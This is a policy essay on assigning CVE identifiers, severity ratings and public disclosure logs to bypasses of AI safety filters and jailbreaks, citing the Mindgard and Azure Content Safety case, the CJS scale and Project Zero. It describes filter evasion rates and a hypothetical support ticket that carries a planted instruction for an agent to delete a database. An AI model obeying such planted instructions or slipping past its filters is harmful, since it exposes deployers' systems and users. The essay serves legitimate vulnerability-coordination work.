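The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability in two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first, which Cattell and colleagues used as their definition, requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is CERT/CC's broader definition, a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy. A filter bypass easily fits the second part, but it is unclear whether a flaw must satisfy both.

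Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may not refuse to give a bypass an identifier solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud, and it should issue one whether or not a fix exists. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may give the remaining weakness a new identifier or keep the old one.

The main obstacle is a rule that CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A classifier with a published miss rate is imperfect detection. In Mindgard's tests, modified attacks cut Prompt Shield's detection rate from 89% to 7%. That seems fundamentally ineffective, but a strict CNA could reply that the classifier still caught most of the unmodified attacks.

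The previous version, the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, was more favorable to finders. It made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails to do so. If a filter's documentation listed a type of attack, a finder with a repeatable method of that type could quote the documentation as support. The new rules no longer list this exception, a change the program describes as a clarification. The listed exceptions are only examples, so a finder can still make the same argument.

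Other rules help the finder. If the vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should issue the identifier. In practice, the result will depend heavily on who receives the request, and the vendor often receives it first:

1. The finder asks the CNA responsible for the product, which is often the vendor.
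2. If the flaw is already public, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, stays silent or has announced in advance that it won't number such flaws, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists.
3. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to issue an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
4. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the program's dispute procedure.

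A finder can therefore get around an unwilling vendor more easily after publication than before it, which is a small and probably unintended reason to publish early. Under the August rules, a CNA loses its right to decide first if it accepts requests only under conditions that would prevent someone from issuing an identifier and publishing the record. A vendor that took reports only through a bounty with a blanket non-disclosure agreement would probably lose that right.

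The rules contain almost nothing specific to AI, and specialists disagree about how to apply them. The CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, heard in January 2025 that the program's AI Working Group had surveyed its members on when to issue CVEs, with "surprisingly mixed results". In October the group showed the Board a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. It emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

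### NVIDIA, OpenAI and CERT/CC

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the same view. NVIDIA, which publishes AI models as well as making chips, proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions for almost every known attack. It argues that a jailbroken model is working as trained, and that the fault lies with an application that did not detect or limit the attack. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because the sabotaged file is a distinct object that people can track.

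This argument is hard to apply to safety products. The identifier seems to belong to the filter, because the filter is the part of the application that is supposed to detect the attack. But most filters are themselves models, and a filter that misjudges a prompt is also working as its developer trained it.

NVIDIA's two questions are more useful here than its conclusion. A filter that repeatedly lets attacks through has failed at its intended function, which is security. The answer to the second question varies by bypass. Robust Intelligence's bypass worked 99.8% of the time against one downloadable file, so companies could have used an identifier to find exactly which file to replace. A weakness that nearly every classifier shares would fail this question, because its identifier would show only that classifiers can be fooled, which is already known.

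OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, so it can assign CVE identifiers to flaws in them. Its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025), excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses and refers people who find them to its safety channels. OpenAI will generally issue identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers, presumably because customers have nothing to install. But a silent fix leaves customers unaware that a filter was failing, and the CVE Program has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services.

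OpenAI's refusal also isn't final. Under the CVE rules, a published policy of not assigning CVE identifiers counts as a refusal, so someone with a public jailbreak of an OpenAI product could ask a Root to decide. They would still have to overcome the rule about imperfect detection.

CERT/CC seems more willing to issue CVE identifiers, at least for reports that arrive through FLARE-AI. But Lauren McIlvenny's statement to CMU was about AI flaws in general, so it doesn't commit CERT/CC to assigning identifiers to filter bypasses, and CERT/CC must also let the responsible CNA decide first. Its help would matter most when a small guardrail company isn't a CNA, because the finder would otherwise have to work out who else to ask.

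### CVEs for prompt injection

CVE records usually classify a flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. CWE-1427 covers products that combine outside text with a developer's instructions in a way that the model can't tell them apart. In mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a Luxembourg vulnerability database, listed 29 CVEs in this class.

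The four examples below come from CIRCL's page and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a listing of the same class in another database.

| CVE identifier | Product | What an attacker could do | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, a platform for software developers | Read a private entry in a project's task list | 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run code on the machine that hosts an AI agent | 0.8.5 |
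| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab | Cause commands to run in other users' names | 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS, a monitoring tool | Read the assistant's hidden instructions | None listed |

In each of these CVEs, the attacker gains access to data or a machine. None was assigned because a model wrote something harmful. The OpsTree record shows that the access can be quite minor and that a CNA will publish a record with no fixed version.

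The Amazon flaw is the closest of the four to a filter bypass. GCVE describes it as a way around the step where a person approves the agent's next action, so it defeats a safeguard. But that safeguard was an ordinary coded check, which Amazon could correct in a new release.

CWE-1427 is a poor match for most bypasses. According to its guidance, jailbreaking may have a different root cause and so belong in a different class. The case for assigning the application a CVE would be strong if someone used a filter bypass to steal a customer's records, but weak if they used the same bypass to obtain an insult.

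### Firewalls, scanners and antivirus software

Security products that detect attacks have received CVEs for decades, and one of them, the Core Rule Set, closely resembles an AI filter. In September 2022, its developers announced four CVEs for partial bypasses, one for each method. The announcement, OWASP CRS's *CRS version 3.3.3 and 3.2.2 covering several CVEs* (2022), now directs users to versions 3.3.4 and 3.2.3 instead of the two in its title, but the four identifiers have stayed the same. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-39955* (2022), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists which older versions one of the bypasses affects.

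A nearer precedent is a bypass of Picklescan, a tool that checks downloadable AI models for malicious code. The tool's blocklist left out one dangerous component, so a malicious model could pass the scan. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) lists versions up to 0.0.20 as affected and classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

In the cautionary case of antivirus software, attackers constantly rewrite malware until scanners stop recognising it. The rule about imperfect detection means a CNA shouldn't normally assign a CVE identifier to each successful evasion, but there are exceptions. CVE Find's *CVE-2012-1445* (2012) describes one kind of altered program file that got malware past four vendors' products because of an error in how they read such files. CIRCL lists a 2009 CVE for an IBM product that missed malware in altered archive files, apparently for a similar reason.

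All of these records concern a rule, list or file reader that the vendor could find and correct. Some AI filter bypasses also have a cause that the vendor could correct. A filter that never scans a type of attachment it is meant to scan has a coding mistake, which has as good a claim to a CVE as a firewall bug. If the classifier reads the whole text and gives it too low a score, the case looks much more like ordinary antivirus evasion. An outsider testing a hosted filter may be unable to tell which has happened, so the vendor would have to investigate before anyone could apply the rule properly.

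### A CVE record for the Azure case

Mindgard's March 2024 report on Azure AI Content Safety is a good test case. Mindgard says Microsoft's security response centre classified the findings as vulnerabilities. Under the current rules, other CNAs should accept that judgement, so the findings could qualify for CVE identifiers without an argument about whether imperfect detection is a vulnerability.

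AVID's entry, AVID-2026-R0435, already provides part of a record. It names Microsoft and the product, credits the finders and gives the date of the report, but it leaves the deployer blank and lists no impact, affected versions or fixed versions. The table below adds what a CVE record would need. Since no real CVE is known, the table uses the prefix CVE-1900, which the CVE Program reserves for examples.

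| Field | Entry | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0001 | Yes |
| Product | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety, harmful-content filter | Yes |
| Affected versions | The service as it ran in February 2024 | Partly, because CNAs may use dates |
| Fixed version | "Stronger mitigations" by 29 October 2024 | No |
| Cause | The classifier scores some harmful text too low | In words, but no CWE class fits well |
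| Description | A repeatable method gets hate speech past the filter | No, because it would fit many other bypasses |
| Public reference | Mindgard's post | Yes |
| Hosted-service tag | Unknown | Not without more information from Microsoft |
| Credits | William Hackett and Lewis Birch, Mindgard | Yes |

A record is valid without a fixed version, since the rules only recommend one. But a deployer who read this record in 2026 would learn only that the filter had a weakness in early 2024, not whether it still does. The format also labels each version as affected, unaffected or unknown, and none of these describes a filter that now stops nine out of ten attempts with the reported method. Microsoft could add the measured catch rate and the date of the test, but a scanner could not interpret either.

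The hosted-service tag raises a similar but smaller problem. CNAs must use it when a flaw exists only in hosted products, and must not use it when the flaw also affects copies that customers run themselves. Microsoft offers Content Safety in both forms. Mindgard's published account doesn't make clear whether the weakness affected the customer-run versions, which are the ones a deployer might have to fix or update.

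A CNA needs reasonable evidence before it issues a CVE identifier, although a CVE record has no field for reproducibility. If Microsoft had denied the finding and a Root had examined it after the classifier changed, the Root would have had to rely on Mindgard's saved results. A Root could repeat the test on a downloadable classifier, as long as the finder reported the threshold and whether they had tested the original file or a retrained copy.

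The description is the most difficult field. It should distinguish the flaw from similar ones, but for a bypass in ordinary language, the distinguishing detail may be the method itself. CVE descriptions can be vague, though. IBM's 2009 record begins with "Multiple unspecified vulnerabilities". The finder of a bypass could publish a cryptographic commitment to the confidential report, and the record's public reference could include it. Two records with nearly identical descriptions would then still refer to distinct reports.

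A flaw can't keep a CVE identifier if nobody ever discloses it, because a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must then reject the identifier. An identifier can still be useful during an embargo. OpenAI, for example, often reserves one while it works on a repair and tells the finder the number, so both can use it to refer to the flaw before public disclosure.

### What counts as one flaw?

The Azure record also presents Mindgard's findings as one flaw, although Mindgard's post covered several methods and two classifiers. Under the CVE Program's basic test, two problems should get separate identifiers if the vendor could fix them independently. A CNA that isn't sure should issue only one. Products that share the vulnerable code must share an identifier, while products with the same weakness in separate code should each get their own.

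Suppose a finder has two methods for bypassing Porchlight, the invented filter from the ladder of detail. Both methods also work on a rival filter with its own classifier and on a third product that resells Porchlight's classifier. The finder demonstrates each method with 100 messages.

| Counting unit | Identifiers needed |
|---|---|
| The input | 200 |
| The method | 2 |
| The product's failure against a method | 4 |

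Giving each input its own identifier would not work. A message with a few words changed would count as a new flaw, but one round of retraining might stop 100 such messages at once, so they are not independently fixable. This method would also reward vendors for the weakest kind of repair, because they could close a record by blocking the exact text.

Assigning an identifier to each bypass method gives researchers a common name for a technique that works on many products, and would help a coordinator track how far it transfers. But a deployer couldn't tell from the identifier whether its own filter was affected. No vendor would own the record, so none could mark it as fixed. NVIDIA's complaint that some proposed CVEs merely restate a known class of attack applies most strongly to this approach.

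The best unit for disclosure is a product's failure against a method, because it has an owner and somebody can test whether it still occurs. At least one vendor, Sangfor, works in a similar way, shipping a separate update for each new technique. The reseller in the example needs no identifier of its own because it shares Porchlight's classifier. Under the CVE rules, a vendor that is a CNA must also notify the supplier of a faulty component if that supplier is a CNA. For Cloudflare's Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard, this would partly solve the problem of Meta not learning about a bypass.

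This unit could still produce many records, since the twelve attacks and eight models in the MLCommons benchmark would make up to 96 combinations. The boundary between one method and the next can also be unclear. CNAs have handled such doubts before. The 2012 antivirus record covers all four vendors under one number, with a note that it may be split later if the error arose separately in each product. It seems right to treat bypasses the same way, starting with one identifier and splitting it when the evidence justifies doing so.

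After a partial fix, the CNA should normally keep the original identifier open as long as variants of the same method still work. If each surviving variant got a new number, a vendor that blocked one wording after another would build a long list of "fixed" flaws while its filter remained just as easy to bypass.

### Other numbering schemes

Several organisations already number or catalogue AI flaws outside the CVE Program.

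| Scheme | Who issues entries | What one entry covers | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | The AVID database | A report about a system | Still adding entries in 2026 |
| CERT/CC notes | CERT/CC | A case, which can include several flaws and vendors | Active, but many vendor statuses can stay unknown |
| 0DIN | 0DIN, a commercial bounty programme | A jailbreak, tested against successive models | Retests known jailbreaks on new models |
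| LVE | Volunteers, after review | A test of a model for one weakness | Few contributions |

AVID's great advantage is that it accepts guardrail evasions without requiring them to qualify as vulnerabilities. But the Azure entry's number dates from 2026, two years after the report, so nobody could have used it while Microsoft was working on the fix. The entry also lists no versions or status, which makes it more useful as a citation than for tracking fixes.

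CERT/CC's note numbers suit bypasses that work on more than one product. VU#667211 put two jailbreaks and eight services under one number and recorded a status for each company it listed. But the number alone doesn't show which jailbreak or product somebody means.

0DIN does the most useful maintenance of the four because it checks whether old jailbreaks still work. However, it concentrates on models, so a deployer who wants to know about a particular filter would need the same tests run on it.

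LVE (Language Model Vulnerability and Exposure) places the most emphasis on reproducibility. Starlog's *LVE* explains that each entry contains a model's exact settings, a prompt template and a small program that checks whether the attack succeeded. Contributors then add recorded examples. This solves the problem of the vanished classifier about as well as outsiders can, but it puts working attacks in a public repository, so it is unsuitable for a bypass that a vendor hasn't yet addressed. The project also doesn't automatically repeat its tests when a new model comes out.

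A finder who can't get a CVE could use an AVID or CERT/CC number instead. That number would help deployers only if the vendor also cited it in its release notes and customer warnings, so that deployers could connect those notices to the finder's report.

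## How should the severity of a bypass be rated?

People who cite the same identifier for a bypass may still disagree about how urgent it is. CVE records for ordinary software flaws often include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Vendors of AI filters need something similar to decide which bypass to repair first.

A rating also helps a finder or coordinator decide whom to tell. Telling more people raises the risk of a leak, and that risk is easier to justify when the bypass exposes weapon designs than when it exposes rude jokes. The length of the embargo depends less on severity than one might expect, because the daily harm cancelled out in the simple model of embargoes. Severity matters most at the top of the scale, where a single successful use of the bypass could do irreversible damage and the finder may have good reason never to publish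 the method.

Without an agreed scale, a dispute about severity can take a long time to resolve. Two weeks after the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity of the reported jailbreak was still contested.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

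| Axis | What it measures | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same method works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
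| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four marks to get a provisional level. The grader can raise this level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a combination with other unfixed flaws, and the lack of any near-term mitigation. The last reason needs a narrow reading because few bypasses have a complete fix, and a grader who raised the level of every bypass without one would raise most of them.

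Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The scale now has a probable successor. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum.

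### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a score depends on its date. Log4Shell is a flaw in a widely used Java component that let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives its CVSS score as 10, the maximum, and estimates that a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is CJS-0, because scanners already detect Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

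Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10. CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. A company that never updated its copy of Log4j is still in danger, whatever the CJS level.

A CJS level therefore means little without a date. Anthropic's example compares separate jailbreaks, so it doesn't settle whether someone should later rescore an old one. The rule against lowering a level seems meant to stop graders from arguing a total down, not to prevent a new assessment years later. A sensible record would keep the first level with its date and add any later one beside it.

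Measuring against whatever is currently available means the baseline moves over time. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk but the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

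The baseline may already be high for cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts that asked models for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. An attacker can therefore use the open-weight model to get some of what a jailbroken closed model would provide. However, these rates don't measure the quality of the answers, so the grader still has to compare the outputs.

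Going by Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, Amazon's finding would probably have scored at or near zero for capability gain. The officials who disagreed with Anthropic would have been unlikely to accept that score. The draft would have favoured Anthropic's side. That doesn't make it wrong, but a government might want a say in the baseline before it relies on the severity levels.

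### How publication raises the score

If a finder publishes a confidential method, its discoverability score rises from the lowest value to the highest. This also raises the total score, perhaps enough to reach the next severity level, even though the method and the model haven't changed.

A trustworthy finder who keeps a bypass private gets a lower score for it than someone who posts the same method on social media. If the vendor uses the score to prioritize repairs or set payments, the careful finder waits longer for a fix or is paid less.

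A vendor could avoid this by giving each bypass two scores, one for its current state and one that assumes the method is public. The second score should determine the payment and how much effort the vendor puts into a repair. The gap between the scores shows how much protection secrecy currently provides, which helps anyone deciding about an embargo. The gap would be close to zero for a method that a public tool finds overnight.

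A partial fix is a more legitimate reason to lower the score. If a method that worked on the first try now takes a hundred attempts, it is harder to weaponize. The vendor could then publish a new, dated score, which would give deployers more information than the word "mitigated".

### One bypass, two deployments

Anthropic knows what Fable 5 can do, so it can estimate what an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards. This is harder for the vendor of a third-party filter, because a filter has no dangerous capability of its own and the severity of a bypass depends on the model and tools behind the filter. Resilient Cyber calls jailbreaking a customer service chatbot and jailbreaking a model with autonomous access to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) "categorically different risk events", even if the technique is identical.

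Suppose a shop and a software company both use Porchlight, the invented filter that passes any text mentioning a lighthouse. The shop's chatbot answers questions about deliveries. The software company's agent reads customers' support tickets and can change the company's production systems.

| | Shop's chatbot | Agent with production access |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker might get past Porchlight | A request for an insult | A ticket with a planted instruction to delete a database |
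| Worst likely result | An embarrassing screenshot | An outage and lost customer data |
| What else could stop it | The model may refuse | The model may refuse, or a person may have to approve the change |
| Capability gain | Zero, since anyone can write an insult | Possibly zero, since deleting a database takes no expertise |
| Reasonable response | Wait for the vendor's next update | Restrict the agent's permissions the same day |

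The CJS scale could put both cases at CJS-0. The draft focuses mainly on expertise, but the danger from the agent comes from its permissions. An attacker can download a model that explains how to delete a database, but not access to this company's database. A generous grader could count the agent's access as a new tool for the attacker, but the draft does not clearly provide for this. It is also unclear whether a grader can still raise the level after a zero on the first axis has ended the scoring.

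The scale also covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out much of what filters are meant to stop, including the hate speech that Mindgard got past Microsoft's filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks, but those would still leave out most ordinary content moderation.

It is probably best to split the rating between the vendor and each deployer. The vendor can measure how far a method cuts the filter's detection rate, how many kinds of request it works for, and how much skill it takes. Each deployer can then judge the consequences by considering who can send text to its application, what data the application can read, what it can change, and whether a person approves its actions. Oathout and colleagues similarly score the user's request separately from the model's response. A vendor that screens only prompts can rate the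 request but often never sees the response.

### What CVSS and its rivals can contribute

CVSS already divides its ratings this way. A vendor usually supplies the base score, and a company using the software can adjust it for its own circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to make the same adjustment for jailbreaks, but says most never made it for CVSS. A filter vendor should therefore ask as little of its customers as possible, perhaps by sending the four questions with the warning and stating which answers require action that day.

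The designers of CVSS also developed their scoring method more carefully. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), they sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups. They used these comparisons to rank the groups by severity, then drew the boundaries between levels with expert advice. A score of 7.0 counts as high and 9.0 as critical.

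By contrast, the CJS draft adds up the scores. Suppose one jailbreak gets 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, while another gets 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both total 6, but they may not be equally serious. The first gives experts a major advantage, while the second offers modest help but is easier to find and use. Anthropic and its partners could test the formula by showing experts pairs of jailbreaks with equal totals and asking which they would fix first.

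Even a well-constructed severity score is a poor guide to what attackers will do. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than picking them at random. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. With it, companies can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the effort. CISA has also stopped basing US federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. Agencies now use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision framework that accounts for their own situation.

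The CJS scale partly addresses this criticism, because two of its axes rate how easily attackers could find and use a method. But those scores are a grader's predictions, not evidence of attacks. An EPSS for bypasses would be hard to build today because it would need a long record of which bypasses attackers had used, and most bypasses have no identifier to link those records to. For now, the best evidence is the traffic through hosted filters. A vendor that sees a low-rated method in real attacks should prioritize it over a higher-rated one that nobody is using.

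The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by summer 2026. It covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, and its developers have incorporated SSVC's decision trees. It focuses initially on agents, so it looks more suitable than the CJS scale for the software company in the example. It would be less useful for comparing two jailbreaks that both help an attacker write malware, which is what Anthropic's axes were designed for.

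Neither the CJS axes nor a single deployer's assessment measures how many products a bypass affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that accounts for the number of affected models and vendors, the range of subjects a method works on, and the danger of its outputs. CERT/CC reasoned similarly about the two jailbreaks in VU#667211. Coordinators should use a measure of this kind because they have to decide how many companies to contact.

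### Who should grade?

The vendor is usually the first to grade a bypass, because it receives the report. It also has information that outsiders lack, such as how the classifier scored the finder's messages and whether the method has appeared in real traffic.

Vendors have a reason to grade a bypass low, because a low grade saves them work and embarrassment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to boast of surviving outside tests, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. They add that developers often use unpublished criteria, and that a finding one developer treats as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". A filter vendor has a further excuse, since it can truthfully say that it doesn't know of any customer in danger. Finders have the opposite bias, because a high grade brings them more money and attention.

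Graders can only raise a CJS level, which offers some protection against self-serving vendors. But vendors can still choose low marks, and a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so outsiders should check that mark first. They often can if the vendor or finder shares the prompts and outputs, because the comparison models are available to anyone.

Access is the main difficulty for outside graders. According to a journalist quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying her to assess Amazon's report. But she depended on Anthropic for her copy of the report, and hardly anyone else could check her judgement. Graders also need several kinds of expertise. The CJS draft separates knowledge of cyberattacks from skill at prompting models, and few people have both. Grading a jailbreak that produces biological instructions would also require a biologist.

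Outsiders can assess some of a bypass's severity without the vendor's help. For example, the cost estimates in FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard are a reasonable measure of how easily an attacker could find a jailbreak. Similar tests of commercial filters would let customers check the vendors' own ratings, although the tests couldn't show what each customer had put behind the filter.

A separate question is who should own the scale. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates would lack credibility, and suggests OWASP as the most natural owner. The newsletter's author has a stake in the answer because he is a founding member of AIVSS, whose other founders include people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and government agencies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, so its scale could give developers a common language but would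 not be independent of them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise for vendors that continue to grade their own reports. The vendor would publish its criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and an independent expert could hear appeals. The vendor's leadership would have to approve any override, and the vendor would include overrides in its published statistics, which would reveal a habit of marking findings down. This should cost a filter vendor little, because only disputed reports would need an outside expert. The expert could rule on how badly the filter failed and leave each deployer to assess the consequences. A deployer has little reason to underrate a threat to its own systems, but it has more reason to underrate harm to its users.

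## What would a public log of disclosure attempts achieve?

A public log of disclosure attempts would show the bypass reports a vendor never answered, which the vendor's own statistics can leave out. The finder, or an organisation acting for many finders, would publish that a report exists, who received it and when, and later add the vendor's reply and the outcome. The bypass method would stay private until the embargo ends, or permanently.

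### Google Project Zero's log

The best model is Reporting Transparency, a trial in which Google Project Zero gives early notice of flaws without revealing the method. About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero lists the vendor, product and dates in a public table, which covers flaws reported since 1 June 2025. Once the vendor fixes the flaw or declines to, the entry moves to a second table, which gives the number of days the fix took and the earliest date a user's device is known to have had the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the flaw goes into a third table until the vendor fixes it.

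Willis explains the trial as a response to the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may have repaired its driver, for example, but phone owners remain exposed until the phone maker puts the repair into an update. A public table gives everyone the same notice. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports privately with companies in the phone maker's position, because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

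By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero had listed 107 reports for the year in its public log. Vendors had fixed 57, all but three of them within 90 days, while 44 were still within the deadline and six were overdue. These figures don't show that the log made vendors faster, since they already met most of the team's deadlines before the log's trial began.

The log also can't show whether the upstream patch gap has shrunk, because the column for the first protected device reads "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixes. One row in the 2025 log does measure the gap. Samsung had a fix on 7 October, and the first phone known to receive it did so 21 days later. The maker of a downloadable filter would also struggle to fill in this column, because it can't see who has installed the new file.

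The overdue table is the shortest and most informative. Five of its six rows concern Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of those flaws had gone unfixed for 231 days. According to Google Project Zero's 2025 log, Google took about 200 days to fix each of three flaws in a component called BigWave.

These rows partly answer an objection in Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). He liked the added pressure on vendors but pointed out that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. A reader replied that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's products. Schneier also worried that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic.

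A log can mislead customers even when its host is fair. Apple accounts for 33 of the 44 reports still within the deadline, mostly in software that handles images. This is probably because Google's team was studying that software, so the count reflects the team's research interests more than Apple's security.

Small projects have different complaints. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding bugs, follows the same policy. It reported a flaw in FFmpeg, a free video program that volunteers maintain. The flaw was in code for decoding a 1995 computer game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers questioned whether such a rich company should look for flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. The public notice and 90-day deadline put the same pressure on these volunteers as on Apple.

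In the Hacker News thread *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw warned that a public notice of a reported flaw can help attackers find it. A small project may make only a handful of security-related changes in 90 days, so an attacker who sees the notice can quickly work out which change fixes the flaw. Hosted filters avoid this problem because their vendors don't publish the changes. Downloadable classifiers may be more exposed, since a new file might come out only once a year and the notice gives attackers a reason to compare it with the old one.

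### Other public lists

Mindgard's dated pages are closer to a history than a log. Its page on Meta's Prompt Guard has fields for the dates of discovery, disclosure to the vendor and publication, but Mindgard left the discovery date blank. The page has no field for the vendor's reply, so a reader can't tell whether Meta ignored the report or answered it privately. The page also appears only when the findings are published, so it gives deployers no early warning.

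0DIN's list shows how much a finder's organisation may be withholding. In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* counted 92 reports as public and 767 as hidden. 0DIN gives paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to reports, which it says are the same ones vendors use to patch their systems. That access could help a deployer, but the subscription is worth more the longer reports stay hidden, and each customer is another place from which a method could leak.

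TrendAI, a security company, also sells a head start, but in a safer form. Its Zero Day Initiative acquires reports of software flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors. While a vendor works on a patch, TrendAI's customers get filters that block attacks on the flaw, so they don't need the report. In September 2026, the initiative's *Upcoming Advisories* listed 697 pending flaws, with the severity, the finder's name and a 120-day deadline for each.

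Unlike Google Project Zero, Anthropic hides each project's name in its ledger of open-source flaws until the disclosure period ends. That spares small projects unwanted attention, but a company that depends on one of them gets no warning. Anthropic does publish totals. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of its 5,087 reports and fixed 629.

The only official list of unanswered reports among these is Japanese. Two public-interest bodies, IPA and JPCERT/CC, handle vulnerability reports under government standards and run the JVN portal. If they can't reach a developer, they may publish its name and ask the public for help. JVN's *List of unreachable developers* gives an inquiry number, the developer's name and the date of listing, but no details of the flaw. One developer appears seven times. The newest entry dates from March 2017, so the list is more useful as an example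 of the format than as evidence of current practice.

According to IPA's *Information Security Early Warning Partnership*, a developer counts as unreachable if its contact details are unknown, there is no suitable way to contact it, or it doesn't respond. Publishing the flaw itself is a separate decision. JVN's *Vulnerability Reports JP (unreachable developers)* includes only flaws that IPA and JPCERT/CC have verified and an expert committee has agreed to publish. After a year, a finder who doesn't want to keep waiting can ask to be released from confidentiality.

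| List | Public before the flaw is | Record of the vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | Vendor, product, dates | None, only fixes and missed deadlines |
| Zero Day Initiative | Vendor, severity, dates, finder | None |
| Anthropic | Fingerprint, dates, severity | A total for all projects |
| 0DIN | Number of hidden reports | None |
| Mindgard | Nothing | None |
| JVN | Developer's name, dates | Failure to reach the developer |

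### What an entry gives away

Google Project Zero argues that announcing that Android's media server has a flaw isn't "materially useful" to an attacker, because all complex software has flaws. The same should apply to filters, since attackers already presume that every filter has some bypass. But a log entry may help them guess which filters are easy to bypass.

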